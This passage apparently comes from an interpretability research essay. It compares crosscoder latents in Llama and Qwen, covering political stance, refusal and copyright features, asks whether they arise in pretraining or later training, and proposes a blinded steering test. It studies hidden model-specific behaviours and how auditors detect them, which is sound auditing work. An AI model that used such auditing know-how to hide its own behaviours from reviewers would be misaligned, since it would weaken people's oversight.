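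This suggests that Qwen's political behaviour comes mainly from its later training. The method can't distinguish a deliberate restriction from a side effect, and the study doesn't claim that anyone intended the result. However, Chinese law does give developers a reason to restrict political answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and content rules from 2020, which require filtering and carry penalties.

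Pretraining may also play a part. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that the same prompts ranked in the top 5% of groups for a DeepSeek base model, a result that chat training can't easily explain. Chinese state media in the pretraining data could teach a base model which phrases usually accompany a topic such as Taiwan.

The origin of the American exceptionalism latent is the least clear. Llama could have learned the idea without any decision by Meta, because English web text contains many claims that the United States is the greatest country in the world. But Qwen was presumably trained on many of the same claims, so they don't explain why the latent would be exclusive to Llama. Comparing Llama's base and chat versions with the same crosscoder method would at least show whether the latent appeared during later training.

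### Developers' choices or auditors' expectations

The results so far suggest that models mostly share features for recognising harm and emotion, while features for political stance and refusal policy are more often specific to one model. Developers' choices are a plausible reason. Nearly all large bodies of text describe violence and fear, but a model has a rule against quoting song lyrics only if its developers write one.

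The pattern could also come from what the auditors looked for. Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political latents because of earlier work by Rager and colleagues on topics that language models refuse to discuss. The eight latents in the first table also came from Claude's screening for worrying subjects, which might well have missed a latent for an unusual view of friendship or religious duty.

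Latents unrelated to values can also have clear steering effects. The floating islands latent has a clear meaning, a strong effect on Llama and the highest exclusivity score, but it does not suggest that Llama and Qwen have different values. If Jiralerspong and Bricken had looked for differences in how models describe landscapes, they might have reported a list of exclusive geography latents.

The copyright latent is the best evidence against this explanation, because Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't know about the difference in behaviour before they found the latent. The political latents have another kind of support, since Frank's tests found a real difference in how some Chinese models answer. These are both good reasons to think that the models' policies differ, but they don't show that value-relevant features are exclusive more often than other features.

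To test whether auditors' expectations explain the pattern, a researcher could randomly sample exclusive and shared latents that are active about equally often, without filtering them by subject. The researcher would then steer each latent on the same questions about politics, morality and the model's own rules, and count how often each group changes the answers. The judge shouldn't know which group a latent came from, and the questions should cover kindness and honesty as well as harm. If the exclusive latents changed the model's positions more often than the shared ones, auditors' expectations could no longer explain the pattern.
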